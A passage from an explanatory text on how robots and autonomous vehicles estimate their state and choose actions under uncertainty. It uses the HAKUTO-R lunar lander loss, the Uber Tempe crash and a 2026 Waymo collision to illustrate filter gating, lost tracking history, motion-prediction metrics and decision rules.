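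Suppose the van has now driven away and the nearest object is a wall 19 metres ahead. The laser correctly measures 19 metres, which is 9 metres, or four standard deviations, from the prediction. If the models were right, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 17,000 readings, so the gate discards the measurement. The estimate stays at 10 metres, and the gate discards the next correct reading too. A large innovation means that either the sensor or the model is wrong, but a simple gate always handles it as a sensor error.

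The filter can recover if its uncertainty grows while it accepts no measurements. If each cycle adds 1.5 to the variance, the gate widens from 6.7 to 9.2 metres after three cycles, and the filter accepts the reading. Recovery is slower if the engineers trusted their model more and chose a smaller increase. At 0.01 per cycle, it takes about 400 cycles, or 40 seconds at ten cycles a second.

Several rejected readings that agree with one another are evidence that the model is wrong, since random faults would rarely all produce the same value. Some designs reset the filter after several such rejections. But a jammed or dirty sensor can also repeat a wrong value, so a robot may need a different kind of sensor to tell whether the model or the first sensor is at fault.

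### The loss of HAKUTO-R Mission 1

A rejected altitude reading led to the loss of HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lunar lander that the Japanese company ispace had launched in December 2022. According to the company's flight-data analysis (ispace, 2023), the lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April 2023 and was due to land at about 01:43.

The target lay inside Atlas crater. The lander measured its height above the ground directly below with a sensor that the newsletter Moon Monday identifies as a laser rangefinder. As the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed from the software's own estimate by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified it as abnormal and blocked the rangefinder's altitude data from then on. According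 to Space.com's *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, the computer instead used an altitude calculated from the one expected at that point in the flight.

The lander then carried out the rest of its landing sequence as planned. It slowed to less than 1 metre a second in an upright position, as it should for touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. At that speed it would have needed at least 83 minutes to reach the ground. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and ispace believes it then fell freely. A fall from 5 kilometres in the Moon's gravity ends at about 127 metres a second. SpaceNews reported that a NASA orbiter later photographed the crash site and several pieces of debris.

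The published analysis does not explain how a 3-kilometre cliff led to a 5-kilometre error. Part of the difference may have built up after the software blocked the rangefinder, because errors in a calculated position grow when no measurement corrects them.

ispace had included the rejection rule to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. The danger was real, since a lander that accepted a false reading of 3 kilometres just above the surface might not slow down in time. But the rule had no adequate way to distinguish a broken rangefinder from a cliff, and once it had blocked the data, later correct readings could not reverse the decision.

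The company traces the mistake partly to changing the landing site after it completed the critical design review in February 2021. Its engineers ran many landing simulations, but these did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The uncertainty was epistemic, because the crater rim was a fixed feature that the simulations could have included. Running more simulations over the old terrain would not have revealed the problem.

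### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's software kept receiving data about her but repeatedly discarded the history it needed to predict her movement. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

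*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, reconstructs the crash largely from data that the driving system recorded. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no faults. The road was dry and had street lighting. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 71 kilometres an hour and still more than 100 metres away.

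The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It assigned most classes a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The system predicted an object's path by combining its goal with its previous positions, known as its tracking history. But whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the tracking history in its next prediction.

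| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
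| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system gave Herzberg a new label, it had only one position for her, which is not enough to calculate a speed or to show that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for a history of positions to build up, the system attached the wrong goal to it, because vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane and she was walking across it.

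The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk at that spot, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing elsewhere. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian.

An object's class and its motion are separate parts of the state. Uncertainty about whether an object is a car or a bicycle does not make its position a second ago less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that an object is 4.0 metres from the kerb in one reading and 5.4 metres away a second later. It is moving sideways at 1.4 metres a second, whatever its class. A Kalman filter that tracked position and velocity separately from the label could have kept this information through every change of class.

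The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and its emergency rules then delayed the response. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how abruptly it could build up. If avoiding a crash required harder or more sudden braking, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour.

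The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the lost history mattered. When the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the collision point. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

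The estimation failure was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, and listed Herzberg's impairment by drugs and Arizona's lack of oversight as further factors.

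The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

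After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. This is reasonable evidence that the change fixed this fault, but much weaker evidence that the software can handle other objects and movements the designers had not considered.

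### Maps as stored beliefs

Many autonomous vehicles also carry detailed maps. Uber staff made theirs by manually driving a sensor-equipped car along each route and recording the kerbs, road markings, signs, traffic signals, slopes and buildings. The driving system used satellite positioning to locate the car at startup, then tracked its position mainly by matching lidar data to the map, according to the NTSB.

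A map is a stored estimate of the parts of the environment that engineers expect to stay the same. It helps most when it supplies information the sensors can't, such as the shape of the road beyond a bend. But it describes the street as it was on the day it was recorded, and the software usually treats it as certain.

In the example with three houses, the filter could use the camera's report only because its map gave the colour of each door. Suppose the owner of house 3 paints the red door blue. The robot arrives outside house 3, and the camera correctly reports that there is no red door. The same calculation now gives house 2 a probability of 78% and house 3 only 7%. Because the filter treats the map as certain, it responds to the mismatch by changing its estimate of the robot's position, and the robot delivers the parcel to the wrong house.

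If features change independently at a constant rate r, the probability that a map entry is still correct after time t is

P(still correct) = exp(−rt)

If each map entry had a 1% chance of becoming outdated each month (an invented rate), it would have an 89% chance of still being correct after a year. For a street with 20 mapped features, the chance that all of them were still correct would be about 9%. Scattered changes like these have little effect on the position estimate of a vehicle that matches many features at once, because the unchanged features still determine its position. The NTSB notes that Uber's matching process allowed for slight deviations of this kind.

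Changes are harder to handle when they happen together. Roadworks on a freeway, for example, can move the lane markings, barriers and signs in the same week, so the features that the system would normally use to detect an error in the map are wrong too. Even small works can make part of a map out of date. After the Tempe crash, the city replaced a brick path on the central reservation with rocks and added more signs to stop people crossing there.

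When a reading and a map disagree, the sensor, the estimated position or the map may be wrong. The lander's software treated the sensor as wrong, and the robot outside the blue door treated its estimated position as wrong. One remedy, called simultaneous localisation and mapping, is to make the map part of the state so that a filter can revise the map and the position together. However, a robot that updates its map too readily may record a parked lorry as a permanent wall. A better design would use different rates of change for different objects, such as years for kerbs and hours for parked vehicles.

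### The dispute over internal models

Because stored models can go out of date, a designer might try to do without them, as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did in the 1980s. His view is often summed up as "the world is its own best model". A robot that looks again always has current information, while a stored description may be out of date. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots made of separate parts that ran in parallel. Each part produced one activity by connecting sensing directly to action, without a central model. The robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

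Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, sets out the case for Brooks's approach before criticising it. A robot can go through doors without building a three-dimensional model of the room. It may be enough to detect a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the right arrangement, which takes much less computing. But the shortcut works only while the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door. Brooks's approach therefore moves assumptions about the environment from a map into the design of the robot, where they can still go out of date and may be harder to find.

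Kirsh's main objection is that present perception is sometimes not enough, because a creature guided only by perception can anticipate the future only if there is evidence of it in the present. Acting on perception alone works when the surroundings contain enough clues to choose a move that won't cause serious harm later. It tends to fail when a task depends on what other agents will do, on events beyond sensor range, or on dangers that have yet to arise. Even making tea for guests requires working out how many cups will be needed and whether they will fit on the tray.

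Suppose a robot on a pavement loses sight of a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second behind a van 5.6 metres long. If the robot uses only its current camera image, it cannot detect her for four seconds. A Kalman filter can keep predicting her position, with growing uncertainty, so the robot can slow down before she reappears.

That example needs only a memory and a simple model of motion, which is less than Kirsh was defending. He meant concepts, or an agent's ability to recognise a property in different things and reason about it. He also pointed out that Brooks's robots already contained signals that varied with features of the world, so on a loose definition they had representations too. Brooks opposed something narrower than the word "without" in his title suggests. A later historical review that borrows the title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his description of the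 traditional view, in which a machine needs an objective model of separate objects that it identifies and tracks over time. It also quotes his remark that critics often took him to reject representation altogether.

In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, the philosopher Müller (2007) considered Brooks's approach promising for intelligent agents but not for conscious ones.

Most current robots use both approaches. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, a fast flight controller responds to fresh motion readings while a slower process maintains a map. Other robots use learned policies that convert camera images directly into actions, or learned "world models" that predict how a scene will develop. The textbook places these on a range of designs, from separate hand-built stages to a single trained network, and argues that a robot still has to sense, estimate and act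 in some form. A world model can also be wrong, and engineers may find the cause harder to locate than an overly strict gate in a Kalman filter.

The two accidents support Brooks's concern that a model can override good sensor data. The lander had a correct altitude reading, and the Uber car had detected Herzberg in time to stop. But the accidents do not show that either machine should have worked without a model. A lander that does not predict its altitude has no protection against a broken rangefinder, and even Volvo's simpler braking system had to predict whether a pedestrian's path would cross the car's. A more modest remedy is to add a safeguard that does not depend on the main model. Uber did this after the crash by making Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. The NTSB concluded that the change reduced the risk of testing on public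 roads.

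## People and other machines in the environment

Pedestrians are harder to prepare for than the fixed crater rim that misled ispace's lander. They move toward their own destinations, a machine may not detect them until they are close, and they may change their path in response to the machine.

### How people differ from weather

A gust of wind does not get stronger because a robot has slowed down. In symbols, where u is the machine's action:

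p(next weather | weather so far, u) = p(next weather | weather so far)

When an autonomous car signals and edges towards the next lane, the driver behind may drop back to let it in or speed up to close the gap. The probability of each response depends on how the car moves, so a planner that predicts what the driver will do before choosing the car's action ignores the car's influence on the driver.

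Goals make people more predictable in one respect. A commuter heading for a station entrance will walk round a puddle and then continue towards the entrance. But sensors can't measure a goal directly. A man standing at the kerb may be waiting for a bus or for a gap in the traffic, and his movements over the last two seconds would be the same either way. A sharper camera would locate him more precisely but wouldn't show which he intends.

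### How a motion predictor works

A motion predictor is software that estimates where other road users will go. A neural network converts the recent track of each object, usually with the tracks of its neighbours and a map of the lanes, into several possible paths. Each path has a weight, and the weights add up to one. For a car approaching a junction, the predictor might give 70% to going straight on, 20% to a right turn and 10% to a left turn.

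A single best guess of another vehicle's path would often be worse than no prediction. If a car at a T-junction is equally likely to turn left or right, the average of the two paths runs straight ahead, where there is no road.

Researchers train and test these networks on recorded traffic. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses the Argoverse collection, which contains 323,557 driving sequences from Miami and Pittsburgh. The predictor gets six attempts to predict an object's next three seconds of movement from the previous two.

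Much of the information needed to predict an object's path comes from its surroundings. In one test in *ControlledShifts* (2026), the best path from a simple network that used only the object's own track ended 10.6 metres from the true position on average. AutoBot, an established predictor that also uses the map and the other road users, reduced this to 2.5 metres. Some of the improvement may come from AutoBot's better design. In 37% of scenarios, still none of its six paths came close enough to the truth.

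Predicting each road user separately can also give the wrong probabilities for their combined actions. Suppose two cars reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each is equally likely to go first or wait. Multiplying the separate predictions gives a 25% chance that both drive onto the bridge and a 25% chance that both wait. But the drivers watch each other, so usually one goes and the other waits. A joint predictor estimates the probability of each combination directly and can give "both go" a probability close to zero.

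### What the average score hides

The usual score, called the minimum final displacement error (minFDE), is the distance between the object's true final position and the end of the closest predicted path:

minFDE = min over k of distance(end of path k, true end)

A prediction counts as a miss if none of its paths ends within a set distance of the true endpoint. *LANet* (2025) sets this distance at 2 metres. Both measures score only the best path, even if the predictor assigned it a very low probability. A variant therefore adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability assigned to the best path. The penalty cannot exceed 1.

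In an invented example, 99 out of 100 cyclists ride straight past a parked van and one swerves round an opening door. A predictor has an error of 0.5 metres for each of the 99 but never includes the swerve, so its closest path for the last cyclist is 3 metres off. Its average error is 0.525 metres, only 2.5 centimetres worse than if it had predicted the swerve equally well, and its miss rate is 1%, even though the cyclist it misses is the only one who enters the car's lane.

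A second predictor does include the swerve, with a weight of 1%, so it scores a hit for all 100 cyclists. But if the planner ignores paths with weights below 2%, the car responds no better than with the first predictor.

Real predictors tend to err towards common behaviour. According to *MoCAR* (2026), most of its predictor's errors occur when the network follows the path that best fits the map and the road user makes a later or less common manoeuvre. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found a similar weakness in scores for planners, which choose the vehicle's own path. Neither distance from a reference path nor a single score from human raters reliably measured safety in rare scenes. The worst 10% of scenes for each planner overlapped by only 25% when selected by the raters' scores, but by 73% when selected by the paper's preferred safety measure. The higher overlap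 suggests that this measure reflects something about the scenes themselves, though it could also select the same wrong scenes for different planners.

Unfamiliar places make trajectories harder to predict. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested predictors on data from outside their training sets. The best path from the paper's own model ended 42 centimetres closer to the true position than the nearest competitor's, and its miss rate was 6.7 percentage points lower. In complex scenarios, where an advantage would be most useful, the lead shrank to 8 centimetres and 0.2 points. An earlier method called APE, meant to generalise to new places, did poorly. It chooses among several specialised predictors, and the paper suggests that it chose badly because its analysis of the unfamiliar roads was incomplete.

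Dangerous encounters are also scarce in the recordings. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) searched nuScenes, another widely used collection, and found 18,299 pairs of road users who could in theory have interacted. Only 2.1% of the pairs were safety-critical, a label that requires the two road users to be close together in time. The test portion contained 41 safety-critical pairs, and only six of those could be used to test predictions six seconds ahead. At the usual 95% confidence level, a predictor that got all 41 right could still have a true error rate as high as 7%. If it were tested only on the six and got them all right, the rate could be as high as 39%.

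Collecting more rare footage would therefore help, but only up to a point. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) compared the rarest episodes for a robot navigating city streets with the "hard" episodes, those its model handled worst. About 14% of rare episodes were hard, versus 5% of all episodes, but about three-quarters of the hard episodes were ordinary scenes. Encounters with scooters and cyclists mainly exposed errors in prediction and collision risk, while stops in dense crowds exposed errors in planning.

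None of these tests on recordings can measure how people react to the machine, because nothing the predictor or planner does can change the paths of the people recorded.

### The freezing robot

A robot that ignores people's reactions can become too cautious to move. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

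A robot's predictions of where pedestrians will be become less certain the further ahead they extend. Suppose the standard deviation of each pedestrian's predicted sideways position grows by 30 centimetres for each second ahead. Three seconds ahead, a band of two standard deviations on either side is 3.6 metres wide. A single approaching person then blocks most of a 4-metre corridor, and two or three people leave no path that the planner would classify as safe.

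*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), drawing on earlier work, notes that a robot without a model of how people and robots cooperate can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is going. Better prediction would reduce the robot's uncertainty about people's paths, but may not be enough to prevent freezing.

For example, suppose four people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side down the 4-metre corridor towards a robot that is also half a metre wide. They are evenly spaced, with 40 centimetres between neighbours and between the outer two and the walls. If all four keep exactly to their predicted paths, the robot can't fit through, however good the predictions are. In practice, each person would move 10 centimetres towards the nearer wall, which would open a 60-centimetre gap in the middle.

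The remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, extended a method of this kind called interacting Gaussian processes. In simplified form, with r for the robot's path and h₁ to hₙ for the people's paths, it is

p(r, h₁, …, hₙ | data) ∝ ψ(r, h₁, …, hₙ) × p(r | data) × p(h₁ | data) × … × p(hₙ | data)

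The model keeps the separate predictions but multiplies them by the factor ψ, which is close to zero for any combination in which two paths nearly touch and close to one otherwise. The robot then follows its own path from a likely combination. If people's sideways positions vary by about 20 centimetres, a shift of 10 centimetres is 88% as likely as no shift, and four such shifts together are 61% as likely as four people walking perfectly straight. If all four walk straight, the robot has no room to pass, so ψ is close to zero for any such combination in which the robot moves. A path through the middle, with people shifting slightly, then becomes the natural choice.

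Trautman's group completed 488 runs in dense human crowds to test whether cooperation improves robot navigation. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman concluded from these experiments and from theoretical arguments that a model of cooperation is critical for moving through such crowds safely and efficiently. He was evaluating his own method, though his theoretical argument about a corridor holds regardless of who runs the trials.

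The weakness is in ψ, which is based on the assumption that people will help to avoid a collision. A man reading his phone won't step aside for a robot he hasn't noticed, and a blind pedestrian or a small child may not respond as the model predicts. If ψ gives a collision almost no probability, the robot's planner will largely ignore the outcome it most needs to account for. People may also respond differently once they learn that the robot's plans rely on them moving.

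A robot moving at walking pace can limit this risk by edging forward and checking whether the gap is opening while it still has room to stop. How far it should rely on people's cooperation depends on how bad a collision would be compared with a delay.

In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that predicts where pedestrians are about to leave it stuck or in people's way, and steers round that zone in advance. In difficult indoor scenarios, this cut freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. The robot relies less on people making way, but it needs another route, which the corridor in the example doesn't offer.

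### Road users hidden from view

A motion predictor extends the tracks of objects already detected, so it cannot predict the movement of a child hidden behind a parked van. The planner can still allow for the possibility that someone is there, mainly by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance at which a person could appear.

A car that travels at speed v, takes time t to start braking and then slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

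d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared), a car needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph (27 km/h) and 14.5 metres from 25 mph (40 km/h). The speed is 47% higher, but the stopping distance is 83% longer because the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

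If a child steps out 7.9 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph, the car just stops in time. At 25 mph, the car covers 5.6 metres before its brakes act, has only 2.3 metres left to brake, and hits the child at about 21 mph. Most of the effect of the lower speed therefore comes in the last few metres.

The formula also gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance D:

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t

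With the same delay and braking, the car can stop within 5 metres from about 12 mph. Faster reactions shorten the stopping distance, but even with no delay the car would need 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph. A child who runs at 3 metres a second from 1.5 metres outside the car's path enters it half a second after she appears, just as the brakes begin to act in this example.

### The Santa Monica collision

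At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The best public account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car.

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph in daylight and clear, dry weather. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 12 metres earlier. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front, near the right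 headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport.

The pedestrian in the Tempe crash came from the car's left, so she had crossed most of its width when it hit her near the right headlight. If the car had arrived slightly later, she might have got clear, as she did in most of Volvo's simulations of the crash.

Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports a preliminary police finding that the child crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. In early accounts, including NHTSA's when it opened its investigation, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later placed the SUV, a Suburban, in the drop-off queue instead. The distinction matters for prediction because children can be expected to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time.

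Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's account does not give an impact speed. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

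The claim is physically plausible. At the braking rate used above, a driver who started braking about 0.3 seconds later, a modest difference in reaction time, would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. But the comparison is with a human driver in the same place at the same speed. It leaves out a driver who had noticed the school and the queue and already slowed down, or one driving at the 25 mph limit.

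Waymo's figures also show how much the approach speed mattered. Over a given distance, constant braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, enough to stop a car travelling at 15.9 mph. With the same delay, braking and distance, a car at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. This compares two speeds and does not reconstruct the crash, since a slower car would have been further back when she stepped out. It also does not show that Waymo broke the speed limit.

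The federal investigation covers how the car approached the scene as well as how it reacted. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what Waymo did after the impact.

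The agency asked Waymo for video of the incident alongside the paths its software had predicted for other road users, and for documents on how the cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these requests, but the answers are blank. The public therefore does not know whether the software had allowed for a hidden child before the girl appeared. Neither agency has published a finding on the cause, and the NTSB says it is still investigating all aspects of the crash.

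### When machines meet machines

Other vehicles and robots increasingly run on software too, so each machine is part of the others' environment. Suppose two identical delivery robots meet at a gate that only one can pass through. Each is programmed to wait if another robot is in the way and to try again after three seconds. They stop, wait, start together and stop again. Either robot would get through if it met a pedestrian, but two robots following the same rule can block each other indefinitely.

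Two robots blocking each other's way can break the deadlock by choosing at random whether to go or wait. If each chooses independently with equal probability, the chance that exactly one goes is 50% in each round, and the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Unlike pedestrians, robots can also exchange their intended paths by radio, but only if their makers use the same protocol.

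Vehicles that share software can also repeat the same error. In February 2024, Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after two minor collisions in quick succession in Arizona, as Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters. Waymo said a software error could cause its cars to inaccurately predict how a towed vehicle would move. The direction a towed vehicle points may be a poor guide to where it will go, because the truck in front determines its path.

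Two cars with the same software and a similar view are likely to make the same mistake, so a large fleet provides less protection against mistakes than the same number of independent drivers would. But shared software also makes a mistake easier to fix, since one correction can remove the error from every car.

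## Choosing an action when the state is uncertain

A machine needs more than an accurate belief to choose an action. Suppose a car's software estimates a 2% chance that the water ahead is too deep. Driving on is reasonable if the worst outcome is a wet carpet, but reckless if the car might float away with a passenger inside. Designers therefore need a decision rule that turns beliefs into actions, and most rules require some measure of how bad each outcome would be.

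### Three decision rules

Suppose a car is approaching water that covers its lane. In this example, with invented numbers, stopping has a penalty of 1 for the delay and the small risk to the traffic behind. Driving on has a penalty of 0 if the water is shallow and 200 if it is impassable. Let p be the car's estimated probability that the water is impassable.

The standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Stopping costs 1 whatever the depth. Driving on has an expected cost of

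200 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 200p

The car should therefore stop once its belief exceeds 0.5%. This threshold is the cost of stopping divided by the cost of the accident, so doubling both costs would not change it. Applying the rule requires a probability and a cost for every outcome that matters. The costs must all be on one scale, so someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a flooded car. The rule also allows rare disasters when preventing them would cost more on average. If 1,000 cars each meet water with a 0.4% chance of being impassable, all of them drive on and about four end up in deep water. The total cost is about 800, compared with 1,000 if every car had stopped.

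Another rule caps the probability of harm, and the car takes the action with the smallest other drawbacks among those that stay below the cap. Engineers don't have to assign a value to the harm, but they still need its probability. The rule treats a flooded engine and a drowned passenger alike unless each has its own cap. It can also leave the car with no permitted action. Suppose the cap is 0.1%, the water has a 0.2% chance of being impassable, and a lorry is so close behind that stopping carries a 0.3% chance of a collision. Neither driving on nor stopping meets the cap, and a car that stops by default takes the greater risk.

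Designers who do not trust their probabilities can choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. They need only a list of possible situations and the loss from each action in each one. For a car approaching a puddle, the largest possible loss is 200 if it drives on and 1 if it stops, so it stops at every puddle. If one puddle in 1,000 is impassable, stopping at all 1,000 gives a combined loss of 1,000, compared with 200 for driving through them all.

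The choice also depends heavily on which possibilities are on the list. If an engineer adds the possibility that a lorry behind fails to brake, with a loss of 300, the worst outcome of stopping becomes worse than the worst outcome of driving on. The car then drives into the water, however unlikely that possibility is. The rule works better where physics limits the possibilities, such as how hard a vehicle in front can brake.

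With the original costs and a cap of 0.1%, the three rules lead to different actions at the same belief:

| Rule | Belief 0.05% | Belief 0.2% | Belief 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Drive on | Drive on | Stop |
| Cap on the probability of harm | Drive on | Stop | Stop |
| Best worst case | Stop | Stop | Stop |

### Wrong beliefs and wrong costs

Suppose the car's software estimates a 0.2% chance that the water ahead is impassable, but water that looks like this is impassable 5% of the time. The estimate is too low perhaps because the training data came from a city with better drains. The software calculates an expected loss of 0.4 for driving on, which is less than the loss of 1 for stopping, so the car does not stop. The true expected loss from driving on is 10. A cap of 0.1% on the estimated chance would have stopped the car despite the error, but a cap of 1% would not.

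A belief of 1% would also have been wrong, but the car would still have stopped. When there are only two actions, an error in the belief leads to the wrong action only if it puts the belief on the wrong side of the threshold.

A wrong cost can produce the same behaviour even when the belief is right. Suppose the belief is 5%, which matches the true frequency, but the engineers set the cost of impassable water at 10 because they counted the repair bill and left out the danger to passengers. The software calculates an expected cost of 0.5 and the car drives on. The true expected cost is again 10. Someone watching the car could not tell whether the belief or the cost was wrong, but recalibrating the belief would fix the fault only in the first case.

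The car can also slow down, but evaluating this option requires more estimates that may be wrong. Suppose slowing costs 0.2 and reduces the cost of impassable water only from 200 to 150, because deep water can float a slow car too. The expected cost of slowing and carrying on is 0.2 + 150p, which makes it the best choice only when p is between 0.4% and about 0.53%. Below that range the car should drive on normally, and above it the car should stop.

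If the engineers instead assume that slowing reduces the cost to 20, as it might for a pothole, the range of beliefs at which the car slows widens to between about 0.11% and 4%. At a belief of 2%, the car slows and drives on into the water. The true expected cost of doing so is 3.2, compared with 1 for stopping.

### How small risks add up

A cap on each decision can still allow a large risk over a whole journey. Suppose the cap is 0.0001, or one in 10,000, at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the total can reach at most 1,000 × 0.0001, which is 10%. If every step carries the full permitted risk and the risks are independent, the total is

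1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

A planner that decides ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, so a cap per step means little unless the designer also states how long a step lasts.

The total risk can be much lower if the risks overlap. For example, if the only danger is a brake fault that is present for either the whole journey or none of it, 1,000 steps may be hardly riskier than one. A designer who can't rely on such overlap could divide the permitted risk equally between steps. Keeping the total for 1,000 steps below one in 10,000 would require a cap of one in ten million per step. But an equal split would rule out even one slightly risky manoeuvre on an otherwise safe trip. It is more flexible to set a limit for the whole journey and let the planner use more of it where the road is difficult.

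Large fleets increase the risk further. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*. If each trip had a hypothetical one-in-a-million chance of entering impassable water, this would happen about once every two weeks in a fleet of that size.

### When it is worth stopping to look

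A car can also act to improve its belief. For example, it might wait a few seconds to see how far the water comes up the wheels of the car in front. To compare waiting with stopping for good or driving on, a planner has to account for later readings and decisions.

Engineers describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP consists of the possible states, actions and readings, the motion and sensor models that a Bayes filter uses, and a cost for each action in each state. Because the sensors reveal the state only partially, the policy has to choose actions on the basis of beliefs. The lowest expected total cost from a belief b satisfies

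V(b) = min over u of [ c(b, u) + sum over y of p(y | b, u) × V(b') ]

The first term, c(b, u), is the expected immediate cost of action u. In the second term, y is a possible next reading, and b' is the belief the filter would compute after action u and reading y. Informative readings reduce the second term because they allow better decisions later, so an action that produces them can be the best choice even if its immediate cost is higher.

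Suppose the car estimates a 2% chance that the water is impassable. Driving on then has an expected loss of 4, compared with a loss of 1 for stopping. Pausing has a loss of 0.2 and lets the car estimate the depth from the vehicle in front. The estimate is "deep" 95% of the time if the water is impassable and 10% of the time if it is not.

| Depth estimate | Probability | New belief | Best action | Expected cost |
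|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 11.7% | 16% | Stop | 1 |
| Shallow | 88.3% | 0.11% | Drive on | 0.23 |

The average loss after the pause is 0.32. Adding 0.2 for the pause itself gives 0.52, about half the loss from stopping at once. The pause is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.68.

Pausing to estimate is useful only because the estimate might change the action. At a belief of 0.01%, even a "deep" estimate would raise the belief to only about 0.1%. The car would still drive on, so the pause would be wasted.

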